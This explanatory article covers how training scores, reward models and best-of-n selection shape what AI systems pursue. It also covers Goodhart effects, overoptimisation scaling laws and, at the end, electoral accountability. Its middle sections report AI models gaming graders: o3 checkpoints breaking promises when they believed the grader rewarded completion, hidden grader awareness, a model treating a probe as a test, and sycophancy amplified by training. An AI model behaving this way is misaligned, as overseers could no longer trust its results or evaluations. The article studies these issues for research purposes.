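# How selection signals shape what trained AI systems optimise for

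## What a selection signal is and how it differs from an incentive

A selection signal is a score, judgement or test result used to decide which behaviours, models or people to keep. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) depend on these signals because nobody knows how to write the rules that make a language model useful. Instead, developers let the model produce behaviour, score it, and strengthen whatever scores well. The score is usually a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the developers want. For example, a rater's approval stands in for good advice, and a passed test stands in for working software. The proxy partly determines what the finished system does and what it comes to pursue. Economists encountered the problem of relying on proxies much earlier, in firms that hire and promote people on measured performance, and some of the vocabulary comes from them.

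### One training step

Suppose a language model attempts the problem 25 − (10 + 5) four times. Its answers vary because it picks each piece of text at random, with probabilities that depend on its parameters (the billions of adjustable numbers that make up the network). One answer is 10, which is right, and the other three are 20, which is the result of ignoring the brackets. A short program compares each answer with the correct result and scores the right one 1 and the rest 0.

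Group relative policy optimization, one method of training on such scores, next compares each answer with its group. As *Two Birds with One Stone* (2026) describes it, the training program subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are. In this example the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so the right answer gets roughly +1.7 and each wrong one −0.6. The program then adjusts the parameters slightly to make the right answer more probable and the wrong ones less, with a penalty for drifting too far from a reference version of the model. *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) presents the procedure as a loop in which the program draws some prompts, generates a group of outputs for each, scores every output and updates the parameters.

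If all four answers had been wrong, the model would have learned nothing from the step. *RePO* (2025) points out that when every answer in a group gets the same score, every adjusted score is zero, and that this happens most with problems that are far too easy or far too hard. A signal can only select among behaviours that occur. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay on what training favours, applies the same reasoning to cheating. It says that many current models probably finish training without some tricks that would have scored well, because they never happened to try them.

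Researchers call this kind of training reinforcement learning. The model's policy is its rule for choosing outputs, which assigns a probability to each possible output, and the grader is whatever process produces the scores. Code can grade arithmetic but not a letter of condolence, so for tasks like the letter developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare outputs and say which they prefer, and a separate model, called the reward model, learns to predict those preferences. The reward model then grades far more outputs than any team of people could read. Developers can also combine graders. The essay on behavioural selection gives the example of a coding system whose score is the number of test cases passed plus a reward model's rating.

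### Outputs, models and products

Within a training run, outputs compete. A laboratory also chooses among whole models. It saves checkpoints (copies of a model at different points in its training) and may train several candidates before it releases one. The essay on behavioural selection notes that companies look at a model's test results, what they can read of its internal workings, and their own impressions from using it, and that they change the training when they dislike what they find. After release, products compete for users. A model that people adopt and pay for gets more copies and a similar successor, while one that people abandon disappears.

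These levels differ in that a training step changes a single network, while a release decision keeps one model and shelves the others without changing any of them. The levels can also favour different models. A model that seeks a high training score by any available means may do very well in training and then fail the laboratory's own checks. The essay argues that past discussion of what AI systems will pursue has paid too little attention to this.

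### Selection without foresight

An incentive is a consequence that an agent foresees and acts to obtain or avoid. A salesman on commission visits one more customer because he expects the commission. If he did not know about the commission, it would not influence his decision.

Selection can work without the knowledge or intent of those being selected. The economist Armen Alchian illustrated this in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950). Thousands of travellers set out from Chicago, each picking a road at random, and only one road has petrol stations. Soon the only travellers still moving are on that road. An onlooker might think they had planned their route, though none of them had. If the petrol stations then move to another road, the pattern of traffic changes even though no traveller has changed course. Alchian was challenging the assumption that firms maximise profit.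 Firms that make a profit survive, whatever their owners intended, so an economist can predict which kinds of firm will prevail without knowing anyone's motives. He thought that real firms imitate and experiment rather than act at random, and that the market determines which of the results survive.

Selection and foresight often produce the same behaviour, but selection can also favour behaviour that an agent responding to the incentive would reject. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) describes such a case. Copies of an agent all face the same choice between completing a task and observing a rule of conduct. The environment rewards the task in 80 percent of generations and good conduct in the other 20 percent. Each copy that chose the rewarded action leaves a fixed number of copies, and the others leave none. A copy that knew these odds and cared only about its own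 success would choose the task every time and succeed 80 percent of the time. But a population of such copies would die out in the first generation that rewarded conduct. The population that grows fastest in the long run splits 80 to 20 between the two actions, even though each copy then succeeds only 68 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). The exact split depends on every copy in a generation facing the same conditions and on unrewarded copies leaving no descendants. Because of these assumptions, and because the supporting experiments use small neural networks, the case shows that selection can have this effect but does not describe any deployed language model.

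Brennan and colleagues also observe that economists who study incentives generally take an agent's preferences as given, whereas evolutionary theorists try to explain how the agent came to have them. With trained AI systems, it is hard to avoid asking where the preferences came from, because the process that scores the model also makes it.

### Ringer's dogs

*Models Don't "Get Reward"* (Ringer, 2022) argues that reinforcement learning never gives the model its score. The model acts, a separate process scores the actions, and gradient descent then alters the parameters, calculating which small change to each would make the good actions more likely. Ringer therefore rejects the common comparison with a dog that gets a biscuit for sitting, likes it, and learns to sit for more. If the model were conscious, he suggests, it would wake with no memories, act, black out, and wake again slightly different,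 without ever learning how well it had done. He instead compares training to asking a hundred dogs to sit, breeding the ones that do and killing the ones that don't, which eventually produces dogs that sit on command without any dog ever having been given a biscuit.

Ringer used the comparison to explain an experiment by Langosco and colleagues with CoinRun, a simple video game. They trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, and scored it on reaching the coin. When they moved the coin to the left, the agent still went right. On Ringer's account, this happened because "go to the coin" and "go right" earned the same score throughout training, so training on that score could not select for one over the other. Anyone who thinks of the coin as something the agent wanted has to explain why it stopped wanting it.

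Readers who commented on the post found weaknesses in this argument. Breeding is a poor analogy for gradient descent, which works on one network and uses exact information about how each parameter affects the score. A breeder has no such information. A closer analogy would be a single dog whose brain a surgeon adjusts after every trial, though breeding fits the choice among finished models better. The coin example also fails to separate selection from incentive. If a dog gets biscuits for answering sums and every answer happens to be 6, it will learn to put its paw on 6. This happens because solving the sum and choosing 6 earned the same reward in every lesson, and the problem arises whether or not the learner foresees a biscuit.

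Other commenters noted that some designs connect the model to the reward more directly. Many systems train a second component to predict reward, and it often shares parameters with the policy. Ringer granted that Decision Transformers take reward as an explicit input. He still maintained that in the standard methods the policy observes its environment but never the score, and the objections do not refute this narrower claim. He also agreed that talk of "selecting for" a trait conflates the claim that a model with the trait would score well with the claim that training is likely to produce such a model. The difference matters because a system's initial behaviour and the order in which it tries things also affect the result of training.

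### When a model knows about its grader

A language model could learn to seek reward without ever seeing it, so Ringer's stronger conclusion does not follow for language models. He wrote that since the model never sees the reward, any goal it learns must be something other than getting more reward. But language models read an enormous amount of text before reinforcement learning begins, some of it about how developers train and grade language models. A model that can work out what a grader probably checks can write accordingly, just as a student can write for an examiner without ever seeing a mark. If that improves the score, training strengthens the habit, and selection has then produced a system that responds to incentives.

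*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) reports behaviour of this kind in checkpoints of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, taken from a training run aimed at capabilities, without safety training. The researchers made two versions of each checkpoint by training it further on invented documents. One set of documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other set said the reverse. Both versions were then given a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise. For a checkpoint from late in training, the version trained to believe that the grader rewards completion broke its promise 87 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for the other version. For an earlier checkpoint, the figures were 40 and 24 percent.

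The twins had the same history of scores from the o3 run, so that history alone cannot explain why they behaved differently. They differed in their beliefs about what each authority wanted. The history also mattered, because the late checkpoint was far more sensitive to those beliefs than the early one. Both the history and the beliefs therefore affected behaviour in the same model. How far the result generalises, and whether it means that models aim at reward itself, is still disputed.

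### Hidden action and hidden type

Economists call the party that delegates a task the principal and the party that carries it out the agent. Problems arise between them because the principal cannot see everything that matters about the agent. An employer may see a salesman's monthly sales but not how hard he worked or what he promised his customers, which is called hidden action. The employer may also be unable to tell, before or even after hiring him, whether he is able or honest, which is called hidden type. Paying for results is a common way to address hidden action through incentives, while interviews, references and probation address hidden type through selection.

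Both problems turn up in AI development. A grader that checks only the final answer cannot distinguish a model that solved the problem from one that found the answer key. If two checkpoints pass the same tests, the results don't show a laboratory how each would behave in other situations. Unlike employers, developers can read a model's written reasoning and measure activity inside the network. Written reasoning is an incomplete guide, though. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic report on Claude Opus 4.8, in which a monitor of internal activity detected signs of grader awareness in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes, even though the prompts did not mention grading and the model never wrote about it.

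The comparison with employment has limits. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) argued that employees bring their own desires to the job, whereas misalignment in AI comes entirely from the principal knowing something the agent does not, because people could program in the correct reward function if they could state it. The coin-collecting agent is evidence against the claim about AI. Its reward function was correct, at least for the levels it trained on, and it still learned to run right. Specifying the right score determines what training rewards, but not which of several dispositions that earn the score the system will end up with.

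### What it means for a system to have an aim

For most purposes, a system's aim can be defined as whatever its behaviour keeps tracking when things that used to occur together no longer do. While the coin was at the right-hand end of the level, nobody could have said whether the CoinRun agent aimed at the coin or at the edge of the level, but moving the coin showed which it was. The essay on behavioural selection similarly treats motivations as a way of predicting outputs from inputs, without claiming that anything shaped like a motive exists inside the network.

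In *Reward is not the optimization target*, the essay that Ringer was restating, Alex Turner (2022) calls a system a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. His example is an agent that would rather collect the reward for eating pizza than eat the pizza. This definition does not require the system to represent reward internally. Højmark and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which a model is reward-seeking only to the extent that it represents its grader and its beliefs about the grader guide its actions. A system that prefers reward out of habit, without representing its grader, could therefore meet Turner's definition but not be reward-seeking in their sense.

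Aims in this sense matter because behaviour in training can conceal them. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up to the earlier essay, compares a system that pursues high scores as such with one that has only learned a set of tricks suited to its training tasks. Both will exploit a faulty test, but only the first is likely to look for new and drastic ways of getting a high score when the opportunity arises. Systems with the same training record can therefore behave very differently after release.

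To find out which system they have, developers must deliberately separate circumstances that usually occur together, and a capable model may notice. When Højmark and colleagues stated in the prompt that the user preferred one style of code and the grader another, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in one transcript treated this as a test and wrote the code the user preferred. This is one reason they planted the beliefs through training documents instead.

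## How selecting on a score changes a model, and when it goes too far

Each training step makes high-scoring answers slightly more probable, and over thousands of steps the changes add up. Developers usually limit how far the model moves, because a model trained only to raise its score can become unstable or learn to exploit mistakes in its reward model. Most often they add a penalty on Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the trained model has moved from the starting model. To compute it, one divides each output's probability under the trained model by its probability under the starting model, takes the natural logarithm, and averages over the outputs that the trained model produces. The result is in nats. A model that always gave an answer it used to give one time in a thousand would have moved by ln 1,000, or about 6.9 nats.

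### The basic equation

Suppose that training finds the best possible compromise between a high score and a small divergence, meaning the policy that maximises

average score − (1/b) × KL divergence.

Here b is the selection strength. When b is small the penalty dominates and the policy barely moves, and when b is large the score dominates. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, start from the known solution to this problem (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback):

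new probability = starting probability × exp(b × score) / Z,

where exp is the exponential function and Z is whatever constant makes the probabilities for a given prompt add up to 1.

The proof uses the KL divergence of a candidate policy from the policy in the formula, which equals log Z minus b times the quantity that training maximises. Since log Z is the same for every candidate, the best candidate is the one with the smallest divergence. The smallest possible divergence is zero, and only the policy in the formula achieves it. Korbak, Perez and Buckley point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) that the starting model can also be read as a prior belief about what a good answer looks like, and the scores as evidence that updates it.

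Only differences between scores matter, so adding ten points to every answer's score changes nothing. If two answers start out equally probable and one scores a point higher, the higher-scoring answer ends up about 7 times as probable as the other at b = 2, and about 55 times as probable at b = 4.

Many papers use the inverse of b. They write the penalty as β times the divergence, so the weight becomes exp(score / β) and a large β means weak selection. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) follows this convention, while Shapira and colleagues use β for the strength itself. Anyone comparing values of β across papers has to check which convention each paper uses, or the effect will appear reversed.

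### Why traits spread

A trait can be anything measurable in an answer, such as its length, its tone or whether it contains a citation. Differentiating the formula with respect to b shows how a trait's average changes as selection gets stronger:

change in the trait's average per unit of b = covariance of the trait with the score.

The covariance is the average of trait times score, minus the average trait times the average score. It is positive when outputs with more of the trait tend to score higher. Differentiating the exponential brings down a factor of the score, which gives the first term, and differentiating the constant Z gives the second. The covariance is taken over the policy's outputs at that selection strength, so it changes as the policy does.

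Under this rule, a trait spreads if it correlates with high scores, regardless of what the developers wanted. This holds whether the trait causes those scores or just appears in the same answers. Shapira and colleagues derived the rule for sycophancy, where the trait is agreement with a user's false belief, but their theorem covers any bounded trait.

Evolutionary biologists have long used a version of the same rule called the Price equation. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, writes it as the covariance of a trait with relative fitness, plus a second term for changes in the trait itself between generations. When selection only reweights answers, the second term is zero, because an answer does not become longer or more polite when its probability rises. Frank stresses that the Price equation is a way of dividing up a change,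 not an empirical claim. The same is true of the rule about scores, so finding which traits go with high scores in a particular system requires measurement.

Suppose 20 percent of a model's answers sound confident, and these score 0.5 higher on average than the rest, with the same spread of scores in both groups. The odds of a confident-sounding answer start at 0.25, and selection multiplies them by exp(0.5 × b). At b = 2 the odds are 0.68, so 40 percent of answers sound confident. At b = 4 the share is 65 percent. The table shows this case and two rarer traits with the same half-point advantage.

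| Starting share | b = 2 | b = 4 | b = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | 65% | 97% |
| 1% | 2.7% | 6.9% | 60% |
| 0.01% | 0.03% | 0.07% | 1.5% |

A rare trait spreads slowly at first, fastest when about half the answers have it, and slowly again when most do. This is because the covariance depends on how much the trait varies, and a trait varies very little when nearly all or nearly none of the answers have it. Shapira and colleagues note that, in practice, if a model almost never gives way on some question, whatever the user believes, there is hardly any variation for selection to act on.

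The assumption of equal spread matters because only the two groups' average scores count when selection is weak. As b rises, the exponential weights give more influence to the highest-scoring answers. Suppose that plain answers all score 0, while 90 percent of bluffing answers score −0.5 and the remaining 10 percent impress the grader and score 2. Bluffing answers then average −0.25. If a fifth of answers start out as bluffs, weak selection (b = 0.5) reduces their share slightly, to 19.6 percent, but stronger selection raises it to 24 percent at b = 1 and 59 percent at b = 2. Shapira and colleagues prove that reversals of this kind can happen. In this example, a laboratory that used a short, mild training run to test whether training encouraged bluffing would see bluffing fall slightly, even though the full run would increase it.

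### Variation and path

A behaviour with a starting probability of zero stays at zero, because the formula multiplies the starting probability. In practice, training can also miss very rare behaviours, because it strengthens only what the model tries. The formula raises the probability of an answer that occurs once in a billion tries if its score is high enough, but a training run may never sample that answer.

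The harder objection is that real training may not reach the result the formula describes. The formula assumes that the probability of each answer can change independently, but a neural network produces all its answers from one set of parameters. Gradient training changes those parameters in small steps from their current values, rather than picking at random from all the models that would score well. A high-scoring model may be out of reach because the models between it and the present one score badly. Gradient training also tends to settle in broad regions where many similar models do well, so a strategy that works only when executed perfectly is less likely to emerge than an equally rewarding one that still works when executed imperfectly.

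Whether a model learns a trick also depends on how the trick's parts score on their own. Suppose a trick needs two unusual moves, each of which the model makes once in a thousand attempts, so that at first they appear together once in a million. If the first move alone raises the score, training makes it common. The whole trick then appears about once in a thousand attempts, and training can make it common too. If the first move alone lowers the score, training suppresses it, and the trick may never appear, even though the complete trick would score the same as in the first case.

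Shapira and colleagues acknowledge the gap. They analyse an idealised problem with no network in it, and say that standard algorithms are designed to approximate its solution when run nearly to convergence with a flexible enough model. Frank's work partly closes the gap, starting from populations. In a population, the change in a trait is its variance multiplied by the slope of fitness against the trait. As the population narrows towards a single point, the slope becomes a gradient and the geometry of the parameters replaces the variance. Breeding dogs and adjusting one network therefore have the same mathematical structure, which weakens the objection that breeding is a poor analogy for gradient descent. But the geometry determines which directions are easy to move in, and it differs between networks. The covariance rule is much more reliable for predicting which way common traits will shift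 early in training than for predicting where a long run will end.

### Selecting on an imperfect score

Selection doesn't require any training. In best-of-n, a model draws n answers, a grader scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. Shapira and colleagues show that this also reweights the starting policy, and that the description is exact in this case. Best-of-n multiplies an answer's probability by n × u^(n−1), where u is the fraction of the model's answers that it beats. With n = 100, an answer at the 99th percentile becomes about 37 times as probable, and a middling answer almost never appears. Only rank counts, so the margin between scores makes no difference. The divergence of best-of-n from the starting policy is log n − (n−1)/n, which is 3.6 nats for n = 100.

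Best-of-n makes it easy to calculate what happens when the score is a flawed proxy. People usually call this problem Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about British monetary policy in 1975. The calculation shows that the law's popular wording, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," is too strong as a general claim.

Suppose an answer's true quality follows a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1), the grader's error independently follows the same distribution, and the proxy score is the sum of the two. The highest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 2.51. The proxy score has a standard deviation of 1.41, so the highest-scoring of 100 answers has an expected proxy score of 1.41 × 2.51, or about 3.55. Quality and error contribute equally to the spread, so on average each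 accounts for half of the winning score. The chosen answer therefore has an expected true quality of about 1.77, compared with 2.51 if the choice were based on true quality directly.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the general version. When quality and error are both normally distributed, the real fraction of the proxy gain equals the variance of quality divided by the total variance. If the error had three times the variance of quality, only a quarter of the gain would be real. The best of 100 would then have a proxy score of about 5 and a true quality of 1.25.

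In this model the proxy overstates progress, but choosing from more answers always improves true quality on average. With equal variances, choosing by proxy from 10,000 answers brings true quality to 2.7. It takes about 3,000 answers to match the result of choosing on true quality from 100. Noise of this sort makes selection inefficient, but if average quality falls as n grows, something else must be wrong with the proxy.

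### Errors with heavy tails

The errors in a score may occasionally be enormous. A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of extreme values shrinks more slowly than any exponential function. When an answer's quality and the error in its score are independent and normally distributed, both usually contribute to a very high score. If the errors are heavy-tailed, a very high score usually comes from an ordinary answer with an extreme error.

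Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a KL penalty is unreliable when the errors have a heavy tail and true quality does not. Under these conditions, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average proxy score and arbitrarily little divergence from the starting model, yet have no more true quality than that model. They call this catastrophic Goodhart.

A numerical example illustrates their construction. If the probability that an error exceeds t is 1 in t³, errors above 1,000 occur in one answer in a billion. Changing the policy so that they occur in one answer in a thousand, with everything else left alone, raises the average proxy score by about 1.5 points, with a KL divergence of 0.013 nats from the original policy. The same gain requires less divergence when the errors are larger and rarer. A policy that produces errors above a million once in a million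 answers also gains 1.5 points, with a divergence of about 0.00003 nats. If the score followed a standard normal distribution, the same gain would require at least 1.1 nats. True quality stays the same under both changed policies, because nearly all the answers are the same as before and the altered ones are no better.

Selecting every answer that scores above a threshold on the proxy has a similar outcome. Kwa and colleagues show that if the proxy's errors are independent of quality and heavy-tailed, average quality returns to where it started as the threshold rises (under slightly stronger conditions on the tails). If the errors are independent but light-tailed, average quality grows without limit, provided quality has no upper bound.

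The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not whether training would find one. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the score and the divergence would both grow, which could still allow some real improvement. Bounding the score rules the problem out, but it also ignores genuine extremes, which matter in settings such as stock trading. The available evidence on reward models is also fairly reassuring. Kwa and colleagues used a reward model called Starling 7B-alpha to score 16,000 texts generated by the language model Llama 7B-chat, and found an approximately normal distribution. They then searched for strings of text with unusually high scores. A policy that produced the best of these one percent of the time would have a divergence of more than 13 nats and gain less than 0.03 points. The search covered a tiny part of the possible texts and only this one reward model, so there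 could still be a heavy tail elsewhere.

The favourable result requires error and quality to be independent, as well as light tails. Kwa and colleagues describe a proxy that is unbiased at every level of quality but makes errors only on middling answers. Selecting harder on this proxy mostly picks out middling answers with large errors, since large errors produce high scores more easily than high quality does. They suspect that a similar pattern, with errors concentrated on answers that people dislike, explains the declines in quality that researchers had already measured.

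### Overoptimisation in the laboratory

Overoptimisation is the stage at which the proxy score rises while true quality falls. Measuring it directly would take an enormous number of human judgements, so Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its scores as the true quality. This "gold" model labelled pairs of answers by marking the one it scored higher. The researchers trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised language models from the GPT-3 family against the proxies while tracking the gold score, which they could compute for any answer.

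The gold score rose and then fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they fitted

gold gain = d × (a − c × d) for best-of-n,

gold gain = d × (a − c × log d) for reinforcement learning,

where a and c are constants that differ between the methods and depend on the proxy. The first term is the improvement one would expect from an adequate proxy, and the second is the damage that builds up with distance. For best-of-n the curve is a parabola that peaks at d = a / 2c. At twice that distance, or four times the divergence, the whole gain has gone and the model is back where it began. The curve for reinforcement learning falls more gently after its peak and reaches zero at about 2.7 times the peak distance.

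Gao and colleagues chose these formulas by trying out various shapes, so a good fit to the original data is weak evidence for them. Stronger evidence is that the best-of-n formula, which they settled on using values of n up to 1,000 (about 6 nats), correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). The reinforcement learning formula is less reliable near the start, where its slope is infinite, which is impossible.

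Optimising against larger proxies did less damage. More training data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing. A larger language model started from a higher gold score and so had less to gain, but its score peaked at nearly the same divergence as the smaller model's. The researchers had expected a more capable policy to exploit the proxy sooner.

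Gao and colleagues found that adding a KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given divergence but did not measurably improve the gold score. The penalty made training settle at a smaller divergence, much as stopping early would have done. They warned that this result could depend heavily on training settings. If it holds, a penalty can keep a model from going past the peak in gold score but does not move the peak.

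Divergence was also a poor measure for comparing methods. Reinforcement learning diverged far more than best-of-n for the same improvement, because each step starts from the already altered policy, while best-of-n stays close to the original one. The two methods looked much more alike when plotted against the proxy score, though reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak.

Independent normal errors can't produce a decline, so Gao and colleagues looked for the cause in how a proxy scores unfamiliar answers. For example, if longer answers were better throughout the proxy's training data, it would keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. They called this extremal Goodhart, a term from David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's classification, and thought it was the main cause of the falling part of the curve. This fits well with Kwa and colleagues' explanation, because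 a proxy that fails on strange answers makes its largest errors where quality is low. A proxy can also reward a feature that merely accompanies quality, as length accompanies informativeness, or fail to measure some aspect of quality.

The classification includes deliberate manipulation of the proxy, which Gao and colleagues did not expect from the GPT-3 family models they had. There is no reason to extend that judgement to today's systems. A larger limitation is that they defined the gold model's scores as the truth. In real training, human labels are themselves a proxy for what people want, and the experiment could not measure any overoptimisation that arises from the difference between the two.

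The same pattern appears without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimization rearranges the basic equation. If the trained probability equals the starting probability times an exponential of the score, then the ratio of the two probabilities determines the score, up to a constant, and a program can fit the policy directly to people's preferences. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) tested this method and two relatives on summarising Reddit posts, using models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters. With GPT-4 as the judge, quality under all three methods rose and then fell as the model moved further from its starting point, and runs with large KL budgets did best after only a quarter of one pass through the data. The largest model trained with IPO, one of the three methods, showed little or no decline.

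Rafailov and colleagues found that Gao's curve for reinforcement learning fitted their win rates well. A parabola in d, the shape Gao and colleagues gave for best-of-n, fitted about equally well. The rise and fall is therefore better established than its exact formula.

### How much optimisation the data can support

None of this gives a developer with a certain amount of preference data a way to decide how far to optimise. Gao and colleagues varied the amount of data but could not find a clean rule for its effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons in the training data and K is the KL budget, the largest divergence allowed, then the achievable gain in true quality grows roughly as

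√(the smaller of log M and K).

They derive it from a simplified world in which each possible response has a true quality drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. For any given prompt, a fraction p of all responses is relevant. Somebody compares M pairs of responses without knowing which prompt will come up, and a policy must then choose a good response.

The upper limit has two parts, the first of which comes from the divergence budget. The starting policy selects responses without information about their quality, so on average it gets a response of average quality. By a standard inequality from information theory, a policy that may diverge from the starting policy by at most K nats can raise the average of a normally distributed quantity by at most σ√(2K), where σ is the quantity's standard deviation under the starting policy. This limit applies even to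 a policy with perfect information about quality.

The second limit comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The data give no information about any other response, so choosing one brings no expected gain. At best, selection picks the best of about 2pM responses. The expected maximum of that many normal draws is at most about σ√(2 log(2pM)), which grows very slowly as M increases. The smaller of the two limits applies.

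Aouad and colleagues show that a policy can come close to the upper limit. They spend all the comparisons on about √(2M) responses, comparing every pair to get a complete ranking. The policy then draws about exp(K) relevant responses from this set and picks the highest-ranked. The upper limit allowed for 2M responses, but for large M and K the two results differ by a factor of at most about √2, because the logarithm of √(2M) is half the logarithm of 2M. The same growth rate holds when the comparisons are noisy, given enough of them.

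Aouad and colleagues then repeated Gao's experiment on a larger scale. A reward model with 70 billion parameters served as the gold standard, and the proxies had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. The training data ranged from 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they generated 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. They then applied best-of-n at many values of n and recorded the highest gold score reached with that proxy.

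For the smallest proxies with clean labels, the square root of log M accounted for 99.2 percent of the variation in those peaks, compared with 80 percent for the square root of M and 57 percent for M itself. Across all three proxy sizes, the square root of log M accounted for 97 to 99 percent with clean labels. Only the two smaller sizes were tested with noisy labels, and for these it accounted for around 95 to 96 percent when noise had reversed a third of the labels. Replacing best-of-n with exponential reweighting made hardly any difference.

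These figures are good evidence that returns to data diminish steeply, but weaker evidence for the square root. For the smallest proxies, plain log M fitted almost exactly as well with clean labels, at 99.0 percent, and slightly better with noisy ones. The square root fitted better by a statistically significant margin only for the larger proxies with clean labels. Each fit uses ten models, and the two curves have nearly the same shape over this range of M.

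If the rule is right and p is 1, increasing the data 500-fold, the full range of the experiment, raises the ceiling on quality by only about 40 percent. Doubling the ceiling would require raising the number of comparisons to the fourth power, from a thousand to a trillion. Collecting more comparisons of the same kind therefore soon becomes an inefficient way to improve a model.

Aouad and colleagues recommend an optimisation budget close to log(pM). A smaller budget leaves some of the information in the data unused, and a larger one risks overoptimisation. Nobody knows p for a real system, so the formula can't give the budget in nats. But it does imply that each doubling of the data justifies increasing the budget by log 2, or about 0.7 nats. For best-of-n, that means roughly doubling n whenever the number of comparisons doubles.

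The theory explains why gains level off better than it explains why they reverse. The proof uses an ideal proxy, so raising the budget beyond log(pM) neither improves nor reduces true quality. The decline that Gao and colleagues measured comes from real reward models failing on unfamiliar answers, which the theory leaves out. The theory also assumes normally distributed quality, but the gold scores for the four prompts that Aouad and colleagues examined were all skewed towards low values. They also did not use human preferences or train a policy. Reinforcement learning uses divergence much less efficiently than best-of-n, so a budget tuned on one could be badly wrong for the other.

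## What happens when people are hired, kept or promoted on a measure

The covariance rule applies to people as well as to outputs. If a firm promotes its best salespeople, its managers will have more of whatever tends to go with selling well, whether or not it helps them manage. But people can also learn what the measure is and adapt to it, so a rule about whom to keep is both a filter and an incentive. Political scientists and economists have tried to separate the two effects. The difference matters to a principal because good behaviour that depends on an incentive may stop when the incentive does, while people chosen for their character should continue to behave well.

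### Selecting politicians and sanctioning them

Fearon (1999), in *Electoral Accountability and the Control of Politicians*, distinguished two ways voters can use elections. They can sanction poor performance by voting out politicians who govern badly, which gives those in office a reason to work. They can also select and keep in office good types, meaning politicians who are able or honest, or who share the voters' aims.

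Voters can punish a politician only after the work is done, so their threat to do so may not be credible. Suppose voters threaten to dismiss a lazy mayor, and she is lazy for four years but still more capable than her challenger. Dismissing her would give them a worse mayor and would not recover the four years. Voters who look ahead will therefore re-elect her, and if she foresees this, the threat won't make her work harder. The threat is credible only when voters expect the challenger to do at least as well. If all politicians were identical, voters could follow any rule of punishment without losing anything, but they would have no better candidate to select. When politicians differ, forward-looking voters choose the one they expect to govern better, and they use past performance only as evidence of that.

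Aruoba, Drazen and Vlaicu (2019), in *A Structural Model of Electoral Accountability*, point out that the two uses don't conflict if politicians differ only in whether they need an incentive to work. In that case, some governors work hard regardless, and others work only to be re-elected. Poor results then suggest that a governor is of the second type, so dismissing her both punishes poor performance and improves the voters' chances of getting someone better.

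### When good performance hides the type

Even when voters care only about ability, politicians work harder if they face an election, because good results make them look able. *Accountability and Information in Elections* (Ashworth, Bueno de Mesquita and Friedenberg, 2017) shows that this extra effort can make it harder for voters to tell who is able. In the paper's model, a politician serves one term, faces a challenger and serves a second term if she wins. Nobody, including her, knows how able she is. Voters see only results, which depend on her ability, her effort and luck. In the second term she faces no further election, so she makes as little effort as possible. Voters therefore choose based only on what her first-term results suggest about her ability.

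An invented example shows how effort can get in the way. Suppose half of all politicians are able, and politicians produce the following results on average. Luck adds a normally distributed amount with a standard deviation of 2.

| Effort | Able politician | Less able politician |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 20 | 0 |
| Moderate | 22 | 18 |
| Hard | 22.5 | 21.5 |

If incumbents make a moderate effort in the first term, the two types differ by 4 points, and voters using the best cut-off judge an incumbent correctly 84 percent of the time. If incumbents work hard, the difference shrinks to 1 point and voters are right only 60 percent of the time, so the chance of having an able politician in the second term falls from 67 to 55 percent. Ability is worth 20 points in that term, because nobody is working, so voters lose about 2.4 points. They gain only 2 points from the harder work in the first term,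 which leaves them slightly worse off overall.

This happens because effort and ability are substitutes in the example, meaning that effort helps the less able most. When effort helps the able most, it widens the gap between them and the less able, and voters gain in both terms. Ashworth and colleagues prove that effort and selection conflict only when effort and ability are substitutes. They illustrate both cases with a politician's relations with the civil service. A politician whose officials dislike her gains the most from watching them closely, so monitoring is a substitute for good relations. Designing an ambitious reform, by contrast, is more worthwhile for a politician whose officials will work hard to carry it out.

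Aruoba and colleagues studied American governors limited to two terms, using job approval ratings to measure performance. They estimated how much voters gain from discipline, where governors work harder to win re-election, and from selection, where voters keep the better governors. By their estimate, 52 percent of governors work hard in either term. Of the rest, 27 percent work hard in their first term because they could win a second, which raises the share of hard-working first-term governors by 13 percentage points. Compared with a single-term limit, allowing a second term makes voters 4.2 percent better off, and about two-thirds of this gain comes from discipline. Selection contributes less, partly because some governors who work hard only for re-election win it and then stop working hard. If voters weren't misled in this way, selection and discipline would matter about equally.

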